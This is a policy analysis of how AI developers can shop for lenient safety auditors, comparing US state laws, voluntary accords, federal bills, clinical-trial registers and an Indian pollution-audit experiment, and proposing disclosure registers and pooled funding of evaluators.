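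The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with its own framework, and describe any material deviations. This defines failure more clearly than most reviews of frontier models do. But a developer with a lax framework could pass the audit while releasing a dangerous model. If the developer materially relaxes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

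Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish it with a summary and send copies to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. The state's copies are redacted too. A finding that the developer broke its own rules is very unlikely to count as a trade secret, so it should stay public even if the developer redacts much of the evidence.

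The report must also list the people who carried out the audit, and the lead auditor must sign it. Outsiders should therefore be able to notice if a developer changes auditors from one year to the next. But the developer doesn't have to explain the change, and the new auditor doesn't have to contact the old one.

A developer can avoid even this by acting earlier. Suppose it hires auditor A in March 2028. In September, A shares a draft finding that the developer released a model without a test its framework required. The developer ends the contract before A delivers its report and hires auditor B, which produces a milder report in December. The developer publishes B's report in January and has met its duty to have an annual audit. It doesn't have to publish A's finding, because the duty to publish begins only when the developer receives a report, and A never delivered one.

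A could try to prevent this by delivering its final report before the developer had seen a draft. But auditors show clients drafts for good reasons, such as correcting mistakes, and the developer could insist on a contract that entitles it to see one. The developer may also require the auditor to keep information confidential. The Act protects whistleblowers who report violations, but these protections appear to cover the developer's employees and not the auditor's.

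Two other provisions might apply to some of these cases. Before releasing a model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, including how much third-party evaluators were involved. Developers also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that left out a damning evaluation might break one of these rules, but no one could enforce the rule without first finding out about the omission.

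The penalties are small for companies this size. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company the audit duty covers. Developers may care much more about the embarrassment of a bad audit, which gives them a reason to publish a good one but also to shop around for a lenient auditor.

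### Registered auditors in California

In September 2026, California enacted two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that regulate auditors but don't require anyone to hire them.

AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may conduct a "covered AI audit". Both laws define this as a check of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. That definition probably includes an audit of whether a developer follows its safety framework. It may not include a test of whether a model can help someone break into a computer network, because that test examines the model, not the company's controls.

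The client chooses the auditor and receives the report. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), as enacted, requires the report to describe any deficiencies and how to fix them. The report must also list anything within the audit's scope that the auditor could not assess, and any important gaps in the auditor's access. That would make a narrow audit easier to recognise. But the law doesn't require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state. If the auditor finds a serious problem, the client can hire another auditor without telling it about the first.

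AB 1405 has stronger rules on independence than Illinois does. An auditor may not take on an audit if it has any financial, business or other relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic would be harder to reconcile with this rule than with the Illinois clause. Auditors also can't review their own work, such as controls they helped design. An earlier version of the bill would have barred an auditor from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job with the client only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor who hopes to join the client afterwards has a reason to be lenient.

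The law offers some protection against auditors catering to clients. Auditors must use independent and impartial judgement, and their employees can report violations to the state without retaliation. An employee who saw a manager delete a serious finding to keep a client could report it. The state could then investigate, using records the auditor must keep for ten years, and remove the auditor from the registry.

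California may be able to deal with changes of auditor without a new law. AB 1405 lets the state's Government Operations Agency adopt further professional standards for auditors' conduct. The agency could perhaps require a new auditor to question the previous one, as American accounting standards do. Such a rule might not cover every auditor, because licensed accountants can satisfy much of AB 1405 by following their own profession's standards.

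SB 813 covers independent verification organisations (IVOs), auditors that the state designates as experts in assessing AI risks. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set the criteria. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. Each year it must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes to its funding, but it doesn't have to report how many clients failed. Without those figures and some way to check them, the state would struggle to spot an IVO that passes everyone. The state could still suspend an IVO that misrepresented its findings or had a conflict of interest.

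SB 813 explicitly makes using an IVO voluntary. A company might still use one because, if it is sued over harm caused by its AI, the court may consider an audit done to the state's standards, though the audit won't settle the case. But the company could commission two audits and show the court only the better one. The other side's lawyers might force it to hand over the worse one during the lawsuit, but by then the harm would have happened.

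The Business Software Alliance, the software industry's trade association, opposed both laws, arguing that California was creating its own system while national and international standards were still developing. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), OpenAI supported them and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements.

California's proposed Assure Act would go further by placing third-party safety auditors inside major AI companies. It would also extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). Auditors inside a company would have better access, but the company could still shop for lenient ones if it were free to choose them.

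### Smaller experiments in other states

Connecticut passed a law in May 2026 that sets up a pilot scheme for IVOs. The state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five organisations, and a research institute must evaluate the scheme and make recommendations, according to an official analysis (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). Taking part is voluntary. As in California, a company that passes can use the result as evidence in a civil case, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

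The state can watch five organisations much more closely than Illinois can watch an open market. But evaluators in a small market can still be lenient, as Chile's vehicle inspections showed. The evaluation of the pilot would be more useful if it recorded how many companies approached an IVO and then dropped out.

An Ohio bill from December 2025 would create a voluntary licence for IVOs, which the state could revoke if an IVO lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. Each IVO would choose which risks to assess, so a company could pick one that didn't test for the risk the company was worried about and still truthfully advertise that a licensed evaluator had approved its system. Virginia has so far only commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful.

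### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of six companies agreed to the accord in September 2026. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, set up internal controls, bring in outside assessors and have an independent board committee review progress. The government announced no way to enforce these promises, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

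The accord originally had no dates. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a plan for their technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

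The promise sets no date for finishing the audit, so a company can keep it just by signing a contract. If the auditor's early findings are bad, the company can narrow the work, delay it or hire someone else, and it will still have hired an auditor by 31 December. The deadline for hiring auditors also falls a month before the deadline for having any standards to audit against, so a company could ask several auditors what they would consider adequate and hire the least demanding.

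Under the accord, bad findings are reported mainly within the company, where the board committee is supposed to oversee them and the response. An independent committee might well give a serious finding more weight than the managers responsible for the model would. But neither the government nor customers would know about the finding unless the company told them.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord's biggest gap is its failure to define who may carry out the assessments, what independence means and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter rules on who qualifies would probably bring it business and keep out some competitors. But the gap is real, because nothing in the published deadlines would stop a company from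 hiring the firm that designed its controls to audit them, a practice AB 1405 will forbid in California.

Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, objects to relying on promises at all. He told NPR that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. He doesn't appear to share Desai's commercial interest in the answer.

### The case for starting voluntarily

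Mark Zuckerberg defended the accord as a start and said the companies would do more later. The best argument for this view is that the accord calls for auditors about three months after signing, whereas Illinois will wait until 2028 and California's registry is not due until 2029. Models may change a great deal in that time.

A voluntary start could also help regulators write better rules. Evaluators inside companies still have no agreed standards. If a law fixed a detailed test now, developers might learn to pass it while the real risks moved outside its scope. Voluntary arrangements have already produced some frank criticism, such as METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

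But METR's reviews were useful because METR published them, and the accord's deadlines don't cover publication. Regulators will learn little from the companies' experience if it stays private. The companies that sign up willingly are also the ones that need supervision least, and they can leave when it becomes burdensome. It would help a little if each company announced its auditor's name, the scope of the work and the expected date of the report. Outsiders would then notice if an auditor quit or was dropped.

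The accord can't replace the Illinois audit. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its audit only if the rule requires independent audits that are at least roughly equivalent, and the accord doesn't require anything.

### Proposals in Congress

Several federal bills would take some of the choice away from developers. None is law.

The FRONTIER AI Act, as introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by an IVO licensed by the Department of Commerce. A licence gives an evaluator something to lose if the department discovers it has been lenient. Licensing alone wouldn't stop developers from shopping around, because licensed evaluators can still differ in strictness, as the notified bodies do.

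*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer, compares the revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. All three would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce with the power to block dangerous models.

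If only one regulator can grant approval, a developer that fails can't go to another. It might still shop for outside evidence, for example by commissioning three evaluations and submitting the best with its application. The SAFE AI draft would make this harder because the government's own evaluators would already be on site. A government evaluator can also be too lenient, perhaps because of political pressure or because its staff hope to work for the developer later, but the developer couldn't threaten to replace it.

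An earlier draft from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would also rely on licensed IVOs. It would override some state AI laws and protect IVOs from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. This protection could help strict evaluators, because developers couldn't sue them over honest but harsh findings. It would also protect careless evaluators from lawsuits by the people they had harmed, much as uncertain liability protected notified bodies after the PIP scandal.

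Anthropic has proposed its own bill to Congress. As Kalkar and colleagues describe it, the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk" from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Few evaluators could be sure enough of such a risk to report it. Even METR's October criticism of Anthropic's risk report would have fallen well below that threshold. If developers had to disclose only failures that met it, they might have almost nothing to report.

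### The rules compared

The table covers the laws that states and the EU have adopted, plus the two main voluntary agreements. It leaves out Connecticut's small pilot.

| Instrument | Who chooses the evaluator? | Must failures be reported? | Are withdrawals covered? | Who sees the report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, biometric systems | The provider, except for systems used by police, immigration and asylum authorities or EU institutions | Yes, refused certificates | Not clearly | The provider; the supervising authority and other notified bodies learn of refusals |
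| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The AI Office | The AI Office makes the findings itself | The developer can't end the evaluation | The AI Office |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | The developer | Available reports go to the AI Office, subject to confidentiality | No | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| Illinois, from 2028 | The developer | Yes, in the annual audit report | No | The public and the state, with redactions |
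| California, AB 1405 and SB 813 | The client, if it wants an audit | Only to the client | No | The client |
| White House accord (voluntary) | The developer | Only within the company | No | The company and its board committee |

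## What would a duty to disclose failed AI assessments have to cover?

The duty would have to apply to every assessment before its outcome is known. If developers must report only failures, they can end the work before the evaluator reaches a conclusion, and adding terminated contracts to the duty lets them argue about what counts as termination. The duty is harder to avoid if the developer and evaluator register every engagement before testing starts, and later file either a result or an explanation of why there isn't one. Medical researchers already register trials this way, with mixed success.

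### What counts as a failure?

An assessment may not produce a clear pass or fail. For example, a reviewer of a frontier model may write that the risk is low, but that the developer's argument for this is weak and the model has probably crossed a warning threshold. If the law lets the developer decide whether this counts as a failure, the developer will rarely report one, and if the evaluator decides, a lenient one can avoid calling it a failure.

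Kalkar and colleagues propose that before testing, the evaluator record a plan stating the question, the version of the system, its intended use, the methods and the evidence needed to reach a conclusion. The evaluator would have to justify any later changes, and its report would separate the results of planned tests from anything it found by exploring. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) adds that the plan should include the decision criteria and the rate of harmful behaviour the test is meant to detect.

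That rate matters because a small test can easily find nothing. Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards let through fewer than one in 1,000 requests for help with a cyberattack. To be 95 per cent confident of this, an evaluator needs about 3,000 independent attempts with no successes. If the developer cuts off access after 500 such attempts, the evaluator can rule out only rates above about six in 1,000. The developer could then advertise that all 500 attacks failed, and without a plan, readers wouldn't know that the test stopped at a sixth of its intended size.

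Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid finding, so that a company can't improve its result by withholding information. A disclosure law could build on this by requiring the evaluator to rate each claim in the plan as "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient evidence", and to report every rating. A long review then wouldn't have to be reduced to a single pass or fail.

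Developers might still pick claims that are easy to support. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own metrics and to widen their inquiry when they find something unexpected, so the plan should set only a minimum for the evaluator's work.

### What clinical trial registers have achieved

A developer that tries five evaluators and publishes the best result is acting much like a drug company that runs five trials and publishes the best one. Trial registers are meant to expose this by having companies list each trial publicly at the start, so that anyone can see when a result is missing.

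In the United States, sponsors of certain clinical trials must register them on ClinicalTrials.gov within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. They must post summary results within 12 months of the trial's primary completion date, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*.

Many clinical trial sponsors haven't posted their results. *FDAAA legislation is working*, a 2015 study, found results online for only 73 of 243 registered studies, although the law didn't cover all of them. *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials* notes that the FDA couldn't fine anyone for failing to post results until a new rule in 2016, and cites research showing that results from many trials still appear late or never.

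Sponsors can also be selective in what they post. *Reporting of statistically significant results at ClinicalTrials.gov* covered completed trials with posted results. Only half gave an estimate of the treatment's effect, or a p-value, for the first main outcome. Of those, 60 per cent reported a statistically significant result. Significant results seemed much less common among the trials that gave neither figure, which suggests that some sponsors left out numbers that would have made a disappointing result obvious, though carelessness may also explain some of the omissions.

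The clinical trials law also has a narrow scope. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains that the site listed more than 500,000 studies in July 2024, but that most fell outside the legal requirements, including early safety trials of drugs. An AI law that exempted early tests would miss many of the engagements with evaluators that developers are most likely to end quietly.

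None of these studies shows how much selective reporting there would have been without a register. But researchers could count the missing results only because sponsors had registered the trials. Nobody can count the missing evaluation results for frontier models in the same way. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls registration in advance "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation".

### When the duty starts and who files

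A disclosure duty that starts when the evaluator issues its report starts too late, and this is the weakness of the Illinois audit law. Starting the duty when testing begins is better, but the developer could still show the evaluator some confidential documents, listen to its first impressions and leave before testing starts. Signing a contract is a clearer starting point, although a developer could delay signing while the evaluator takes an informal look.

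The law could therefore require a record as soon as a developer signs an agreement with an evaluator or gives it access to an unreleased model or confidential information, whichever comes first. A developer could still ask several evaluators about their methods and prices before choosing one, much as device manufacturers can before they apply. This rule would have put on record any company that started METR's pilot and then quietly left.

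The developer and the evaluator should have to file separately, with entries that match, so that neither can hide an engagement alone. A regulator can easily fine a large developer, but the developer also has the most to hide. American clinical trial law has a similar weakness, because it usually makes the sponsor responsible for registration, and the sponsor is the party that most wants a good result.

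If the work ends early, the developer and the evaluator should also each give their own reason, as American companies and their departing auditors do. For example, the developer might write that its schedule had changed, while the evaluator might write that the contract ended four days after it sent a critical draft.

An evaluator will write that sentence only if it is safe. The law would have to override confidentiality clauses that forbid it. Brundage and colleagues also worry that a developer might sue an auditor whose honest findings hurt its share price. They recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice, but warn against a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm.

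### Who should see the filing?

Different readers need different amounts of detail. Kalkar and colleagues would give the full report to the company and to the body that oversees evaluators. A regulator or court would also get it when the company has to correct something. The public would get a structured statement of what the evaluation covered, its overall result and its limitations.

Their list leaves out the next evaluator, perhaps because under their scheme developers would no longer choose evaluators. As long as developers do choose, the next evaluator has the most immediate use for the earlier findings. A workable division might be:

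| Information | Public | Next evaluator | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator, model, dates and questions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Answer to each question, or each side's reason for stopping | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Draft findings from work that ended early | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dangerous technical details and trade secrets | No | Only what it needs, in confidence | Yes |

The checklist in *Audit Cards* is a good basis for the public statement. It covers which version the evaluator tested, what the evaluator left out, how much time and access it had, how the developer chose it, what the contract restricted and which later changes would make the findings obsolete. Few reports now include this information. Of 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, seven described the evaluators' access and resources. Three covered selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, but mostly for the people whose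 performance was compared with the model's. None described what would make its findings obsolete.

The checklist mentions opinion shopping as a concern but has no question about whether another evaluator had already started the same work. A disclosure law would need to add that question.

### When is a retrained model a new product?

Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between releases at the leading companies, and would require a new review whenever a developer deploys an updated version. They are right that a good result for one version may not hold for the next. But if bad results also expired with each version, a developer could retrain the model slightly after a critical draft report and start with a clean record.

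Brundage and colleagues report that the field has not agreed on how large a change should trigger a new certification. A disclosure law can partly avoid this problem by using a simple rule based on the model's ancestry to decide what the developer must disclose, and leaving the next evaluator to judge the technical question of whether an old finding still describes the model. For example, the developer could have to list every outside engagement in the past 12 months on any model that the new one descends from or that uses the same safeguards, and say what it has changed since.

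Such a rule would produce some irrelevant entries, because a model may share an ancestor with an earlier one but behave quite differently. Letting the developer decide which past failures are relevant would be a bigger problem. The SEC's 2009 proposal on preliminary ratings took the same approach.

Kalkar and colleagues would have the evaluator describe each serious fault and the evidence that would show the developer had really fixed it. After the developer responded, the evaluator would test again, including for new faults that the repair might have caused.

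### One bad draft under three rules

Suppose a developer hires evaluator A on 1 March to test whether a new model's safeguards stop it from helping people break into computer networks. Evaluator A expects to finish by 30 April. On 20 April, it sends the developer a draft reporting that simply rewording a request gets past the safeguards. The developer ends the contract on 24 April and retrains the model to refuse the particular wordings in the draft. On 1 May, it hires evaluator B, which tests fewer wordings, and different ones. On 10 June, evaluator B reports that it found no serious problem. The developer releases the model on 15 June.

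| Rule | What the public can see on 15 June | How the developer can avoid the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Report final failures | B's favourable report | End the work before A's final report |
| Report terminated engagements too | B's report, and a notice that A's work ended early | Let A's contract expire, or agree that A has finished a smaller job |
| Register every engagement before testing | Both engagements, their dates and questions, B's result and A's missing one | Go to B first |

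Under the first rule the developer has nothing to report, because A never reached a final conclusion.

The second rule works if everyone is honest about how the engagement ended. If termination notices are due within 30 days, the public learns of A's departure by 24 May, three weeks before the release. But if the developer hired A for successive two-week periods, it could decline to renew and say it hadn't terminated anything. It could also pay A in full and agree with A to call the work complete. If neither files a notice, the public has no reason to suspect that one is missing.

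Under the third rule, the public has known since 1 March that A was testing the safeguards and expected to finish by 30 April. After that date, A's result is overdue, however the parties describe the end of their contract. The following day, a second entry shows that B is examining the same question for a closely related model, so a journalist could see the pattern without a leak.

The register wouldn't prove that the developer had shopped for a lenient evaluator. The dates would look the same if A had stopped because its only network specialist resigned. Each party's reasons for stopping would help, but the draft would show which had happened, so B and the regulator need it. B could then try A's wordings and close variations to find out whether the developer had fixed the weakness or only taught the model to pass A's test. If B didn't, the regulator would have both documents and could ask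 why.

None of the three rules would catch a developer that had gone to B first, because the register would accurately list one engagement and one favourable result.

### Would developers stop testing voluntarily?

A developer that has to register every engagement may commission fewer. In Herresthal's model, this could leave a serious fault undiscovered. Kalkar and colleagues warn that too little protection for confidential information would deter companies from granting access. They offer no data on the size of this effect, and acknowledge that nobody has established how much protection is enough.

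Researchers' experience of registering studies in advance is mildly reassuring. *Reproducibility* (2025) cites a survey in which researchers associated the practice with more stress and longer projects but still recommended it on the whole. AI developers may react more strongly, because a failed assessment could delay a product worth billions, which a researcher's bad result rarely does.

Where a law requires an annual audit, as in Illinois from 2028, the objection applies only to extra tests. A lighter duty for those tests might be a reasonable compromise. The developer would have to register that they took place, but publish the findings only if it cited the tests as evidence of safety. The regulator would still see any serious faults.

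### Would it punish strict evaluators?

A public register could make it easier for developers to find a lenient evaluator, which they now have to do through gossip. If evaluator A's entries showed four contracts that ended early and several unfavourable findings, while B's showed 20 satisfied clients, developers would know to avoid A.

Regulators and customers could also see from the same entries that B had never found a serious problem. As the earlier arithmetic on pass rates showed, B might just have safer clients, so the regulator would need other evidence to tell whether B was lenient. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same material. If the regulator gave A and B the same file and only B passed it, B's record would be much weaker evidence that its clients were safe.

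That helps only if somebody acts on the comparison. This objection is largely correct as long as developers are free to choose B and the law accepts B's reports.

### Would it reveal dangerous details or trade secrets?

The public can know that a test took place and went badly without knowing exactly how to get past a model's safeguards, which is information that could help criminals. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues that evaluators should state explicitly what they are testing for, to help readers interpret the results. The UK AI Security Institute describes it as arguing for maximum transparency while still allowing "selective disclosure", in which evaluators state their purpose and methods but withhold sensitive material such as biological or cyber datasets and ways around safeguards.

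Publishing the test questions would spoil the test, since developers could train their models on them. The register should therefore list each test's subject and criteria but not its questions.

Trade secrets are harder to protect because competitors could infer from the mere existence of an entry that a new model is nearly ready. The developer could use a code name and file with the regulator at once, while the public entry stayed sealed until the release or for six months, whichever came first. The regulator's timestamp would prove that the plan had not been written afterwards. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) similarly accepts a "timestamped equivalent" of a public registration. In the example, the public would learn about A on release day instead of in March, which is late but still useful.

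Developers would ask to redact findings, sometimes for good reasons. The law could let them remove evidence but never the evaluator's name, the dates or the answer to each question in the assessment. A regulator with the full text could check whether the redactions were justified.

### Would it stigmatise faults that developers can fix?

Testing is meant to find faults before release, and a developer that finds and repairs ten may have a safer model than one that finds none. If newspapers treated every unfavourable entry as a scandal, developers would have a reason to prefer evaluators that didn't look hard. A draft assessment may also be wrong. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have set opportunities to correct factual errors and add missing evidence before the auditor finalises its conclusions.

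The disclosure duty can allow for this by keeping drafts private and giving the developer a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to respond. Security researchers often give software companies time to repair a flaw before they publish it. The final entry could then record that the evaluator found a weakness, the developer changed the model and a second round of tests did not find it. Kalkar and colleagues would keep only unresolved issues visible as issues, along with the company's documented response.

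The developer shouldn't be able to delete the original finding after fixing the weakness, because a record of recurring weaknesses would help the next evaluator decide where to look. The 30-day response period also shouldn't delay the notice that an engagement has ended. Otherwise, a developer could use that time to find a more lenient evaluator and release the model before anyone knew about the first one.

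## What could work where disclosure does not?

The best-tested remedy is to stop the assessed company from choosing its assessor. In an experiment in India, researchers randomly assigned auditors to factories, paid the auditors from a common fund and checked their work. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, and the dirtiest factories cut their pollution. A similar scheme for AI would address both developers going to a lenient evaluator first and evaluators softening their standards to keep a client, which disclosure does not. But an assigned evaluator can still be careless or too friendly with the industry, so someone has to check its work.

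### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year, who visits three times, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and hardly anyone checked the readings.

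In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment ran through 2009 and 2010 and covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. About half stayed under the old system. The researchers assigned each of the other 233 a random auditor, which the plant had to accept. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's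 readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Those auditors had reported 93 per cent of plants within the legal limit for soot and dust, most of them just below it, but the colleges found 59 per cent over it. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the old system's readings falsely showed compliance.

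The new system cut that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them than at their other plants. The reform therefore made firms that had been catering to their clients more truthful where they had less to gain from it, rather than just attracting more honest firms.

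About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the economists' own research network, reports a fall of 28 per cent. Nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. This is probably because honest reports changed what a factory did only if the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

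The companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, describes a parallel experiment that supports the same conclusion. The researchers doubled government inspections at some plants from about two a year to four. Inspectors cited more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly in the preliminary results. The researchers think this was because any serious penalty was still several steps away.

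### Which part of the package worked?

Nobody knows for certain how much each part of the new system mattered, because every plant in it got all of them. The sample was too small to test each part separately.

The accuracy bonus may have helped. Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, just when the bonus began, although something else could have changed at the same time. Tentative evidence suggests that the repeat visits also mattered. Firms that the colleges had recently checked became more accurate at their old-system plants too, perhaps because they began to expect checks there. Higher pay alone probably doesn't explain the results, because the firms that worked under both systems had the extra income but still reported less pollution at plants that had chosen them.

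The experiment can't show what random assignment would have achieved by itself. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. A plant could bribe its assigned auditor if there were no repeat visits. An auditor chosen by the plant would still profit from a reputation for leniency, even if someone occasionally checked its work. An assigned auditor would have a reason not to measure if its fee didn't cover the cost of measuring. This reasoning counts against copying only the common fund while AI developers still choose who gets the money.

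The researchers tentatively estimate the extra cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. Gujarat made random assignment and double-checking permanent, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. Since 2015, software has assigned the auditors so that neither they nor the regulator can influence the choice. But the results were measured in a two-year trial, and over a longer period the people repeating the readings might start colluding with the auditors.

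Pollution is also much easier to check than AI risk. A second team can check a pollution reading by putting the same instrument in the same chimney ten days later. A second team of AI evaluators could repeat an attack on a model's safeguards, but no instrument measures the true risk of a catastrophe. An AI evaluator also needs longer to learn how a developer works than an auditor needs to inspect a textile mill. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in such cases.

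### A pooled fund for AI

Kalkar and colleagues want to separate paying for an evaluation from choosing the evaluator in AI too. Under their scheme, a law would make developers pay a fee in advance, scaled to how much evaluation their models needed. A fund administrator would collect the money, and neither developers nor evaluators would have a say in how the fund was governed. Compulsory industry fees already support the FDA's reviews of new drugs and the body that oversees American auditors.

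When a model needed an assessment, qualified evaluators would bid by submitting test plans. A committee whose members served fixed terms would reject any bid that fell short on method, security, expertise or staffing before comparing prices. If several good bids remained, the committee would rotate the work or hold a competition, considering quality reviews of each evaluator's earlier work. The developer could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it couldn't pick a replacement.

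The fund would pay in stages, for example when the evaluator finished collecting data, when it delivered evidence that others could inspect, and when it submitted its final assessment. To be paid, the evaluator would need to have used certified staff and followed its plan, or justified any changes. It would earn no more for a favourable finding or for finding extra faults, and the administrator wouldn't see the findings. A reserve would pay for repeat tests, which neither the developer nor the original evaluator could veto.

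A developer under this scheme couldn't go to a lenient evaluator first or threaten to dismiss a strict one. But an evaluator could still collect its full fee for faithfully carrying out a weak plan. Gujarat had a bonus for accuracy, whereas Kalkar and colleagues rely on quality reviews that affect an evaluator's future work.

The industry could also gain influence over the scheme. Kalkar and colleagues note that the few qualified evaluators overlap heavily with developers' staff, and cite a warning of "much cultural or social entanglement" between them. Those ties would remain no matter who paid for the evaluation. The fund would also create a new target, since anyone who captured the committee could influence every assignment. Fixed terms, rules on conflicts of interest and annual audits of the fund would help, but Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that political and ideological conflicts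 need more research.

Finding enough people would be hard. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues assume in *Public vs Private Bodies* that investigating a single threat may take up to a dozen auditors. Suppose six developers each release a model every two months, and the fund has each model tested for five threats by 12 people for three weeks. That is 6,480 person-weeks a year, or about 140 full-time staff. Even at $500,000 a person, they would cost about $70 million a year. Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest at least $400 million a year between them in evaluation capacity, so the industry could afford the fee. Hiring 140 experts who don't already depend on the industry would be harder. Most of the institutions in the scheme would also have to start from scratch.

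A voluntary fund could start sooner. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pool their money, with the Frontier Model Forum contributing first. But companies could stop paying if they disliked the results. Kalkar and colleagues point out a similar weakness in Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about the company's decisions on users' posts. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, but the board still relies on Meta to add money to the trust.

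The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a clearinghouse that would both accredit and fund evaluators. That would be simpler than creating several new bodies. However, an organisation that accredits an evaluator and also pays it may be slow to admit that the evaluator does poor work. For that reason, Kalkar and colleagues would keep the fund's governors out of decisions about who qualifies.

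### Should governments do the evaluating?

A government could also employ the evaluators itself. Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, most of them American, including those for aircraft, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, medical software, radio devices and company accounts. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where the risks were serious and uncertain, checking was expensive, the information was sensitive and the industry had only a few large companies. Private auditors did most of the work for radio devices and company accounts, where there was far more to check and a mistake would usually do less harm.

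On this basis they recommend that public bodies take a direct part in testing models for critical risks, such as threats to national security, especially when the tests need access to a model's inner workings. Private evaluators, under public oversight, could check a company's governance and most of its security, and run standard tests that need only an ordinary user's access.

The comparison shows who audits each industry, but not whether they do it well. Stein and colleagues assume, without measuring, that an arrangement works if it suits the industry's conditions. Governments may inspect nuclear plants closely for historical or political reasons.

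The study estimates that a jurisdiction the size of the United States would need hundreds of staff for this work, based on an American generative AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024. The industry has since grown a great deal. Many of the staff would have to be technical specialists, who make up more than 70 per cent of the FDA's auditing teams. Governments can rarely hire such people quickly, so Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of accredited outside experts. These experts would still want repeat business, but it would come from the government, which has less reason than the developer to reward leniency.

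### Checking the evaluators' work

If developers still choose their evaluators, the state can try to make sure that every evaluator they might choose is strict. Licensing evaluators is not enough to achieve this. Under the old system in Gujarat, auditors routinely filed false reports even though they could lose their certification for doing so.

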